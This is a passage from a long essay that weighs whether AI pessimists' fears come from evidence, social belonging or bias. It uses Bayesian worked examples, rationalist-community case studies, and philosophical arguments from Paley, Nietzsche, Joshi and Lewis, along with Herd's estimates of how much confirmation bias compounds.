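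He also noticed that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many pessimists live, often raises people's estimates of the danger, and he suspects social influence is partly responsible. He particularly distrusts workshops and camps that take people away from their normal lives, because he thinks isolation makes people more receptive to unusual ideas, whether true or false. He quotes a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran such workshops, who said after leaving that part of its hidden purpose was "luring people into being scared about AI risk".

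Sempere was there, so his account is good evidence that some people felt this pressure, but weaker evidence that it changed what they believed. People who move to the Bay Area also spend more time with those who know the arguments best, and would raise their estimates if the arguments were good. He adds that he was partly reacting to a view he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

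A forum member who disagreed with Sempere accepted that he might have felt pressured to agree, but had personally felt more pressure to disagree. The idea of AI killing everyone had sounded weird to this person, who had needed time and friends to discuss it with before judging it properly. Like the geology student's history, this one fits either honest learning among friends or gradually giving in to their views.

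### Arguments that nobody looked for

Sempere also describes a bias that could mislead even someone who felt no pressure. A small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous. No comparable community has spent as long on the opposing arguments, because people who find the danger absurd rarely make a career of refuting it.

Suppose there are 40 good arguments that AI is dangerous and 40 equally good arguments that it is safe. Pessimists work on the subject full-time and find 30 of the arguments for danger, while critics have other jobs and find only 6 of the arguments for safety. A fair-minded reader who weighs each argument equally will see 30 against 6, although the full list is evenly balanced.

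One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. Apologists have answers to all the common objections, and many more people work full-time at defending Christianity than at attacking it, so a reader could find the case impressive even if Christianity were false. The forecaster pointed out that the defence of evolution against creationism has the same advantage, so an imbalance of effort does not show which side is wrong.

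The imbalance can also affect how newcomers change their minds. Sempere had heard committed pessimists say that each newcomer rejects their view for different reasons, and that they can win newcomers over by answering each person's objections. Ten newcomers might each give up a different objection without anyone considering whether all ten together were stronger than the answers.

The forum member who had found the idea of AI killing everyone weird replied that pessimists look for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do. Critics may even have put in more effort overall, though it was shallower, the kind that wins a casual argument at the office. The remaining imbalance also matters less because the debate is already old, and someone looking for a thousandth argument is unlikely to find anything as important as the tenth.

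This last point holds if both sides have searched thoroughly. But if the critics haven't searched hard, they may not have found their tenth good argument yet. It helps when believers look for flaws in their own case, but they are rarely the best at finding them.

Sempere's selection effect differs from the belonging account because it doesn't require anyone to want approval. A reader could reason well from a one-sided set of arguments, like Betty, who missed the signs that her candidate was sexist. The costly-belief reply doesn't answer this, because someone who gave up a fortune for AI pessimism could have been misled this way as easily as someone who gave up nothing.

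People can also influence each other through deference. An employee of 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, put the risk at about 5%, partly by taking the estimates of better-informed people and lowering them. People can defer without seeking approval, as a patient does when trusting the judgment of three doctors. But if listeners always lower the estimates they hear, the people giving those estimates have a reason to raise them. The employee mentioned this possibility, and another reader saw no sign that it was happening.

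### High-demand groups

Many AI pessimists belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around a series of essays by Yudkowsky about how to think better. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), examines perhaps half a dozen small groups within or close to it that developed very strange beliefs. The most notorious, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups and calls the wider community "remarkably functional".

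Some of these groups used social pressure in a way that broadly fits the belonging account. In one called Black Lotus, when a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader asked several others for their opinion, then sent someone who agreed with him to talk to the objector. At Leverage Research, an organisation whose researchers lived together, many people relied on the group for housing, meals, friends, romance and therapy, so leaving could mean losing all of these at once.

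But the beliefs that set these groups apart were mostly about psychology, magic or decision theory, not AI. In Brennan's account, AI pessimism was more often a reason for joining. Some people who expected AI to cause human extinction lacked the skills to work on the problem, so they attached themselves to any project that seemed likely to help. Their pessimism came first and created the need to belong, which led the unlucky ones into dysfunctional groups.

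Brennan also found that sacrifice could be attractive in itself. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that the enormous stakes of AI gave people "a story in which they matter". Even guilt and martyrdom could appeal to members, because they could know that they were people who would sacrifice everything for their beliefs. For someone like this, making sacrifices would be partly a benefit.

Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs, rather than isolation or manipulation, were the main cause of the trouble. They had seen the groups up close, but people usually explain their actions by their beliefs.

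Brennan has argued elsewhere that people become rationalists because they distrust authority and like knowing secrets, whether or not the secrets are true. If so, the same temperament could lead a person to both AI pessimism and the rationalist community. Knowing which came first would then be weak evidence about whether one caused the other.

### Leavers and dissenters

Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community. He lived in Benton House, its first group house, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the entire future depended on it. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. His concern about AI seems to have outlasted his time in the house, which counts slightly against the belonging account. But Brennan says many rationalists have followed a similar path, so Blume may have left the house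 without leaving the community.

People who lost touch with the community and then stopped worrying about AI are harder to find than those who kept worrying, since few of them would bother to write about it. Even a dozen examples of people who left and kept worrying would therefore not show what most people do after leaving.

Dissenters are easier to find. The economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky in 2008 and argued against him there about how suddenly AI could overtake humanity. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg called Yudkowsky's plan to solve safety before building AI risky, because others would probably build it first. Two years later, Legg cofounded the AI company DeepMind. Others have been slow to decide. One speaker at a conference in Oakland recalled arriving in America in 2008 and staying with a stranger, who suggested that the speaker give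 up other work to concentrate on AI risk. The speaker was unconvinced but promised to consider it, and was still doing so years later.

These people disagreed openly, and the forum member who rejected much of Sempere's argument began by thanking him for writing it. But a polite reply online is weak evidence that a group tolerates dissent, because a sceptic might lose a job offer or a dinner invitation without ever learning why. Brennan reports that people from Leverage, which was out of favour with other rationalists, had to keep justifying their organisation at parties and so went to fewer of them. The community can evidently make people feel unwelcome, though here the reason was not doubt about AI.

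### Early members, converts, recruits and the public

These cases are not a representative sample. Most of the people in them became famous or chose to write about themselves, and journalists are especially interested in inventors who turn against their inventions. A graduate who moved to Berkeley, made friends and gradually came to agree with them would attract much less notice. The cases show that people can become AI pessimists in several ways, but not how common each way is.

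The belonging account fits the earliest pessimists least well. Yudkowsky could hardly have changed his mind to please a community that did not yet exist, though he may have hoped to create one. He gained his followers and high salary later.

The belonging account also poorly explains why eminent researchers such as Bengio and Hinton became pessimists, since they already had the respect of their field and risked losing some of it. They now have allies who would be disappointed if they changed their minds again. But they could return to a large community of AI researchers, many of whom would be delighted to have them back, whereas Yudkowsky has no comparable community to go to.

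Later recruits fit the account much better. A student today may find a reading group, new friends and the prospect of a salary before forming any opinion about AI. Pessimists will probably choose the reading list. Many recruits may be like Tom, who gained more from his pessimism than he lost. But a student today can also see AI systems far more capable than anything Yudkowsky could examine in 2002, and might become a pessimist because of them. Since the student encounters both influences at once, even the student may not be able to tell which mattered more.

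Most worried members of the public have no connection with any of these communities. RTL Today reports that fears about AI grew in September 2026 after employees resigned from major companies with warnings, so many people probably responded to the news rather than to their friends. Political identity may also contribute, since concern about extinction has risen sharply among American liberals but not among conservatives. A liberal who wants to fit in with other liberals now has a small reason to share the worry. But telling a pollster about it requires no sacrifice, and the costly-belief reply cannot defend people who have sacrificed nothing for their belief.

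## How much should the costs change an outsider's mind?

An outsider usually cannot tell whether an AI pessimist's belief came from studying GPT-4 or from a friendly reading group. The outsider can often see more easily what the pessimist has given up, and can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after learning something new, to work out how much that should count.

### A worked example

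Helen, a librarian, hears about a stranger who believes that AI will probably kill everyone. She thinks the belief may have come from the evidence (40%), a wish for comfort (30%) or social reward (30%). Then she learns that the stranger has visibly lost something because of the belief, such as a job.

She guesses that half of those who believe because of the evidence would accept such a cost, as would half of those who believe for social reward. For people who want comfort, she guesses only 5%, because most of them would drop a belief once it began to hurt. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they only illustrate the method.

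Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the cost under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 imaginary pessimists. The last three rows show the same calculation if social reward makes a visible cost more likely.

| | Evidence | Comfort | Social reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
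| Share who pay a visible cost | 50% | 5% | 50% | |
| Number who pay | 200 | 15 | 150 | 365 |
| Helen's new probability | 55% | 4% | 41% | 100% |
| Share who pay, if social reward makes it likelier | 50% | 5% | 70% | |
| Number who pay | 200 | 15 | 210 | 425 |
| Helen's new probability | 47% | 4% | 49% | 100% |

The cost almost eliminates comfort as an explanation. But in the first version, evidence remains only four-thirds as likely as social reward, because Helen thought the cost equally likely under both explanations. In the second version, social reward becomes more likely than evidence. This could happen if a group trusts people who have cut their other ties, as Ravi's did.

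A pessimist might reply that someone who only wants approval will look for an easier way to get it. If 20% of those people would make the sacrifice, the probability that evidence explains the pessimist's belief rises to 73%. The share who would do so probably depends on the sacrifice. Enduring ridicule from strangers is an easy way to please one's friends, but losing most of a family's wealth, as Kokotajlo expected to, is not. Helen should therefore compare what the pessimist loses with what the group gives in return, since a person who wants social reward will happily accept a loss that the group more than makes up for.

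The 5% could also be too low, since people may adopt a belief for comfort and find too late that it makes them miserable. If a quarter of them suffered visibly for it, comfort would still have an 18% share in the first version.

How much Helen changes her mind also depends on what she first suspected. If she had started with 50% for evidence, 5% for comfort and 45% for social reward, learning that the belief is uncomfortable would have raised the probability of evidence only to 52%. Ng and Jordan mostly accuse pessimists of wanting attention, money or consistency, so the discomfort should barely change the mind of anyone who shares their suspicions.

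To tell whether the stranger believes because of the evidence or for social reward, Helen needs to observe something that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose she discovers that the stranger has also stopped paying into a pension and told nobody. She guesses that 30% of those who believe because of the evidence would do this, 15% of those who believe for social reward and 2% of those who want comfort. The 15% is fairly high because people who acquire a belief socially can still hold it sincerely. In the first version, the probability that the stranger believes because of the evidence then rises from 55% to 72%.

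A news report of one pessimist's sacrifice should also give Helen some evidence about that person, but hardly any about other pessimists. Suppose 100 pessimists all wanted comfort, and each had a 5% chance of making a visible sacrifice. There would be a 99% chance that at least one of them made it, and a newspaper could then truthfully report that a pessimist had given up a career.

### Honest but mistaken

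Helen presumably cares more about whether AI will kill her than about the stranger's motives. Suppose that forecasts like this one come true 60% of the time when people form them from the evidence, and 20% of the time otherwise. If the stranger were her only source, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 36% before learning of the cost. Afterwards, she should put it at 42% in the first version and 39% in the second.

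These changes are small because a belief formed from the evidence can still be false. The stranger may have made a mistake or read mostly one side. Even if Helen became certain that the evidence had persuaded the stranger, her confidence could not go above 60%.

### Martyrs and witnesses

Christians have long made a similar argument about the apostles, who, according to tradition, suffered and died rather than deny the miracles they had seen. In *Evidences of Christianity*, the English clergyman William Paley set out to prove that many original witnesses spent their lives in "labours, dangers, and sufferings" solely because they believed their own accounts. He also argued that no witnesses to other miracles had done the same.

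In his 1794 book, Paley was answering the philosopher David Hume, who had argued that it is always easier to believe that testimony is false than that a miracle happened. Paley imagined twelve men whom he had long known to be honest and sensible. They describe a miracle that they saw themselves and could not have been deceived about. The governor threatens each man separately with hanging unless he confesses to fraud, and they all refuse. Paley then sees executioners rack, burn or strangle them one after another. He was sure that every sceptic would believe them.

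Friedrich Nietzsche took the opposite view about a century later. He denied that a martyr's death is any evidence that a cause is true, or that it makes the cause worth more. He thought martyrs had done harm by making people feel that there must be something in what they died for. In his view, persecutors had foolishly made errors look honourable when they should have politely set them aside.

Nietzsche is right that dying for a claim does not make it true, but he is wrong if he means that it is no evidence at all. Suppose a factory worker says he saw his employer dump chemicals in a river. Helen thinks there is a 65% chance that his story is true, a 30% chance that he is lying and a 5% chance that he misread what he saw. He then gives up his job rather than withdraw the story. If no liar would do that, and an honest man would do it whether or not he was mistaken, the chance that his story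 is true rises to 93%.

Now suppose he forecasts that AI will kill everyone. Helen might begin with a 20% chance that he is sincere and right, a 30% chance that he is insincere and a 50% chance that he is sincere and wrong. If his sacrifice rules out insincerity, the chance that he is right rises only to 29%, because the sacrifice doesn't rule out an honest mistake, which she thought most likely from the start.

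Paley avoided this problem by stipulating that his twelve men could not have been deceived. Nobody can stipulate this about forecasters, because they have not seen the event they predict. Paley also distinguished suffering for an opinion from suffering for something witnessed. He accepted that Protestant reformers had endured a great deal, but said he would have believed in miracles on their word only if they had claimed to see some. A pessimist who gives up a career is mostly in the reformers' position.

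Some pessimists also report events they witnessed. If an employee resigns and says that the company skipped a safety test, the sacrifice is good evidence that the employee did not invent the story. But Coxon was warning about what competition would lead to, not reporting a lapse he had seen, so the loss of his equity is much stronger evidence that he was sincere than that his forecast was right.

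### Joshi's debunking argument

So far, the costs have been evidence for outsiders, but the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi addresses the believers themselves in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* (2022). He argues that people should hold a belief less confidently if they have good reason to suspect that social reward shaped it. This is a debunking argument, which says that a belief deserves less confidence because its cause is unconnected with its truth.

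Joshi starts with John Stuart Mill's remark that the same causes that make someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. But acquiring a belief by accident is not always a reason to doubt it. Someone waiting in a café for a late friend may pick up a history book from the shelves and learn about a medieval city. They could easily have missed the book, but if it is reliable, they have no reason to doubt what they learned.

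A belief is open to doubt when its cause has no connection with whether it is true. Joshi, in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. A sailor without a compass sets off from a random place, hoping to reach Bermuda, and after a while the boat hits land. The sailor should not be confident that it is Bermuda, because the wind had no tendency to blow the boat there rather than somewhere else. Joshi thinks social pressure likewise has no tendency to push people toward true beliefs rather than false ones.

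People can't simply look inward to find out whether this has happened to them, since a socially rewarded belief feels like any other. Joshi compares them to pilots short of oxygen, whose bad decisions look fine to them. A pilot who knows this can stop relying on his own judgement above a certain altitude. Joshi offers three similar warning signs for beliefs:

- Being wrong would cost the individual almost nothing.
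- People who matter to the individual's success reward or punish views on the subject.
- The evidence is complicated enough that nobody can easily check the answer.

The third sign applies to everyone with a view about AI catastrophe, but the second depends on the person. It probably applies to someone whose friends and employer are all pessimists, but it did not apply to Bengio in early 2023, when most of his colleagues shared the view he was giving up. Joshi says this argument does not apply even to a contrarian who denies his group's beliefs for silly reasons, although the contrarian may be wrong for other reasons.

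The first sign unexpectedly gives the costly-belief reply some support. Like Williams's account of socially adaptive belief, it fits pessimists who only talk about the danger better than it fits those deciding whether to give up a career, because the latter have a strong practical reason to find out whether the danger is real. Joshi's argument therefore applies less strongly to people who have made large sacrifices, provided that they formed the belief with the sacrifice in mind and that their group does not compensate them for it. It applies more strongly to those who became pessimists years before they had to give anything up.

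Joshi calls social reward a "partial debunker" but does not say how much a believer's confidence should fall. The fall could be large. In one of his examples, someone draws eight blue marbles and two red ones from the top of an urn and concludes that most of the marbles are blue. They then learn that somebody weighted the red marbles with iron and shook the urn, so the red ones sank.

Suppose the urn is either 70% blue or 70% red, and both were equally likely beforehand. If the ten marbles, eight of them blue, were a random sample, the urn would be 99% likely to be mostly blue. But if the shaking would have left about eight blue marbles on top either way, the chance is still 50%, even though the person counted correctly. A pessimist whose friends avoid mentioning reasons for optimism could be in this position, and so could an optimist whose colleagues avoid mentioning reasons for fear.

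A pessimist could reply that trusting one's own side is harmless if that side is reliable. Joshi grants that someone with a blind preference for a trustworthy oracle would end up with mostly true beliefs. But if there are several supposed oracles and the person picks one for the architecture of its temple, there is again reason to worry. A newcomer who trusts a group's views on AI because its members were welcoming has chosen in much the same way, unlike one who first checked how the group's earlier forecasts had turned out.

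### Reasons for doubting arguments about motives

Critics of debunking often say that it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Suppose a woman reads a warning about water in her horoscope and suspects that her roof leaks. She climbs into the attic and finds a wet patch. The horoscope was a terrible reason to suspect a leak, but that no longer matters because she has seen the patch.

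Someone who infers from the pessimists' motives that AI is safe makes this mistake, but Joshi does not, since he concludes only that the believer should be less confident. Still, where a belief came from matters a good deal to someone who has to take another person's word for it. If the woman's neighbour had heard only that she thought her roof leaked, he would want to know about the horoscope.

C. S. Lewis complained about a related habit in a 1941 essay quoted by Futility Closet (2023). He imagined doing his accounts and believing that he had a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this was wishful thinking, someone would have to "sit down and work through the sum" rather than examine his psychology. If they found an error, they could then look for its psychological cause.

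Lewis called the opposite practice Bulverism, after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anyone, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how the error came about.

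A critic who calls pessimists attention-seekers without answering their arguments is a Bulverist, and so is a pessimist who dismisses LeCun by pointing to his new company. But Lewis overstates his case when he says psychology can never settle anything. A bank manager who cannot see Lewis's accounts would be sensible to remember that Lewis has a reason to exaggerate when he asks for a loan. With AI, nobody can check the whole argument, and Helen can follow only parts of it. For her, considering motives is a reasonable but poor substitute for checking it.

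### A motive for everyone

Even this limited use of motives is difficult because it is easy to find a motive for almost anyone. Pessimists gain attention and a sense of purpose, and optimists can earn money from AI and feel proud of building it. A critic can make the same accusation against optimists, or against people who worry about nuclear war or climate change. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, accepts that motives could push in either direction. Some people want to look forward to a bright future, while others like to think of themselves as farsighted or brave enough to face doom.

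Bayes' rule shows why such stories are weak evidence. If Helen could find a plausible motive for 95% of true beliefs and 95% of false ones, she would learn nothing about whether a belief was true by finding one. She would learn more from signs that a motive had influenced someone. For example, Sempere described feeling pressure to accept particular arguments, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had been afraid of losing status if he stopped rushing to build AI. It would be even better evidence if people's estimates reliably changed when they changed employers, though new colleagues might also have shown them new arguments.

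Joshi's three signs allow a fairer comparison of the two sides. Both sides face the same complicated evidence, and social scrutiny varies within each. Founders who tell investors that the product might kill them could lose their funding, while an optimist at a pessimists' party may risk nothing worse than being out-argued.

The first sign may apply more strongly to optimists than to pessimists who have made sacrifices. An optimistic investor can lose a fortune if AI turns out to be useless. But if AI kills everyone, the investor will be no worse off than anyone else, so the investment gives little extra reason to check for that danger. A pessimist who has given up a salary loses it whether or not catastrophe comes, and will have given it up for nothing if the danger was never real. An optimist who has never thought much about AI may have no group to please, in which case Joshi's argument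 has little force.

However, it would be unfair to hold an optimist's comfortable life against them. Someone who has honestly concluded that AI is safe usually has nothing to give up, so Helen should not expect a sacrifice. A better comparison would be with an optimist who had worked for an AI safety nonprofit, changed their mind, and lost the salary and the friends. Helen should treat that loss as she treats a pessimist's.

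If the argument applies to both sides, it does not favour optimism. A pessimist at 95% and an optimist at 0.1% would both have to move toward the middle, and they might meet at 10% or 20%, which is still AI pessimism. One reader of Herd's article took the range of expert estimates, from 1% to 99%, to mean that nobody knows, and added that all of those numbers are too high for a threat to human survival. Herd agreed that nobody knows, and concluded that governments should slow the development of superintelligence if they can.

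### How far bias could move an estimate

Herd also tried to estimate how far bias might distort someone's opinion about AI. He focused on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is one cause, but people may also distrust sources they disagree with or prefer ideas that fit their other beliefs, so someone can have the bias without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

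Herd thinks small biases compound. When people frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and later remember some of it, they may give the favoured side a little too much weight at each stage. Herd then counts all four stages again for the influence of people they trust.

He begins with someone whose evidence warrants a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. Each number in his table multiplies the odds in favour of what the person already believes, so 1.1 raises them by 10% and 2 doubles them.

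| Stage | Very careful | Careful about evidence | Typical | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Framing, through others | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting, through others | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluating, through others | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
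| Remembering, through others | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| After adjustment | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| A warranted 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

For the typical thinker, the eight numbers multiply to about 9. Herd reduces this because the biases will not all push the same way, and guesses a correlation of 0.7. He describes the adjustment as multiplying the total by 0.7, but the figures in his table follow a different formula:

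adjusted factor = 1 + 0.7 × (total factor − 1)

This gives odds of 6.6 to 1, or about 87%, which Herd rounds down to 86%. His formula is the more sensible of the two, because simply multiplying by 0.7 would make a person with no bias lean against their own belief. The choice matters most for the very careful thinker, whose 58% would otherwise be 52%.

Some of the entries are based on studies. The typical figure for selecting evidence comes from a 2009 review of experiments, in which the odds of people choosing material that agreed with their views were 1.92 times the odds of them choosing material that did not. People rate arguments that suit them roughly 8% to 16% better, and the 1.12 for evaluating evidence is the middle of that range. The 1.4 comes from a 2006 study of knowledgeable people with strong political opinions. Memory studies suggest a bias of about 10%, though some found none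 or the reverse.

Herd acknowledges that the rest is mostly guesswork. He calls the framing figures a "pure wild guess" and says the differences between the four kinds of people are wild guesses too. He set the very careful thinker's biases at about a third of the usual size. He found some research on how trust in a source affects people's evaluation of evidence, but little on the other social effects, so he assumed those were about as large as the personal ones. If we count only the typical thinker's own biases in selecting, evaluating and remembering evidence, a warranted 50% becomes 66% instead of 86%.

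How the question is framed may still matter a great deal. Herd compares estimates by Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six steps and arrived at about 5%. Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well and put the chance of doom above 90%. If someone gives each of three conditions for success a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of success is 12.5%. The same person might also assign moderate chances to six steps towards disaster and find disaster unlikely. Herd says he can make the two approaches agree, but only with some effort.

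A bigger weakness is how Herd turns experimental results into odds. Choosing nearly twice as many sympathetic articles could change someone's odds by much more or much less than a factor of two. Suppose someone reads 19 articles for their side and 10 against, and each one doubles the odds for the side it supports. The nine extra articles would multiply the odds by 512. But if the reader knew the selection was lopsided and allowed for it, the extra articles might have no effect. The participants were also mostly students or paid survey-takers, many of them answering questions about politics, so nobody knows how well the results apply to people who have studied AI for years.

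Helen can therefore use Herd's numbers better as a warning than as a correction. She also can't tell from them which way to correct. If the evidence warrants 50%, a typical pessimist would tell her 86% and a typical optimist would tell her 14%. A typical thinker who tells her 10% might have evidence that warrants about 2%, if the bias was towards pessimism, or 42%, if it was towards optimism.

The outsider should not automatically adjust everyone's confidence towards the middle either. One reader worried that Herd was close to recommending that everyone be less confident, when some people need to be more confident. Two other readers had found they were underconfident, one in a short quiz and the other after some months of forecasting. Herd replied that he thought such people were rare.

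One experiment that Herd cites gives the pessimists some support. In 2002, researchers asked people to test a rule by choosing which of four cards to turn over. Normally, about 15% chose the cards that could disprove the rule, but about 50% did when told that the rule implied they might die early. If AI pessimists dread their conclusion as much as they say, they may have tried harder than most people to disprove it. But four cards are much easier to check than the future of AI, and a pessimist who also enjoys being farsighted has a reason to stop checking sooner.

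Herd's table also leaves out a problem with counting several pessimists. If one researcher resigns and nine colleagues become more worried because they trust that researcher's judgement, Helen may hear ten alarming estimates that rest largely on one person's reasoning. The estimates would not be independent even if all ten people had made sacrifices. Herd suggests that people state two numbers, one based on their own view of the arguments and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. If the ten researchers did this, Helen could give more weight to the first number and avoid counting the same opinion ten times.
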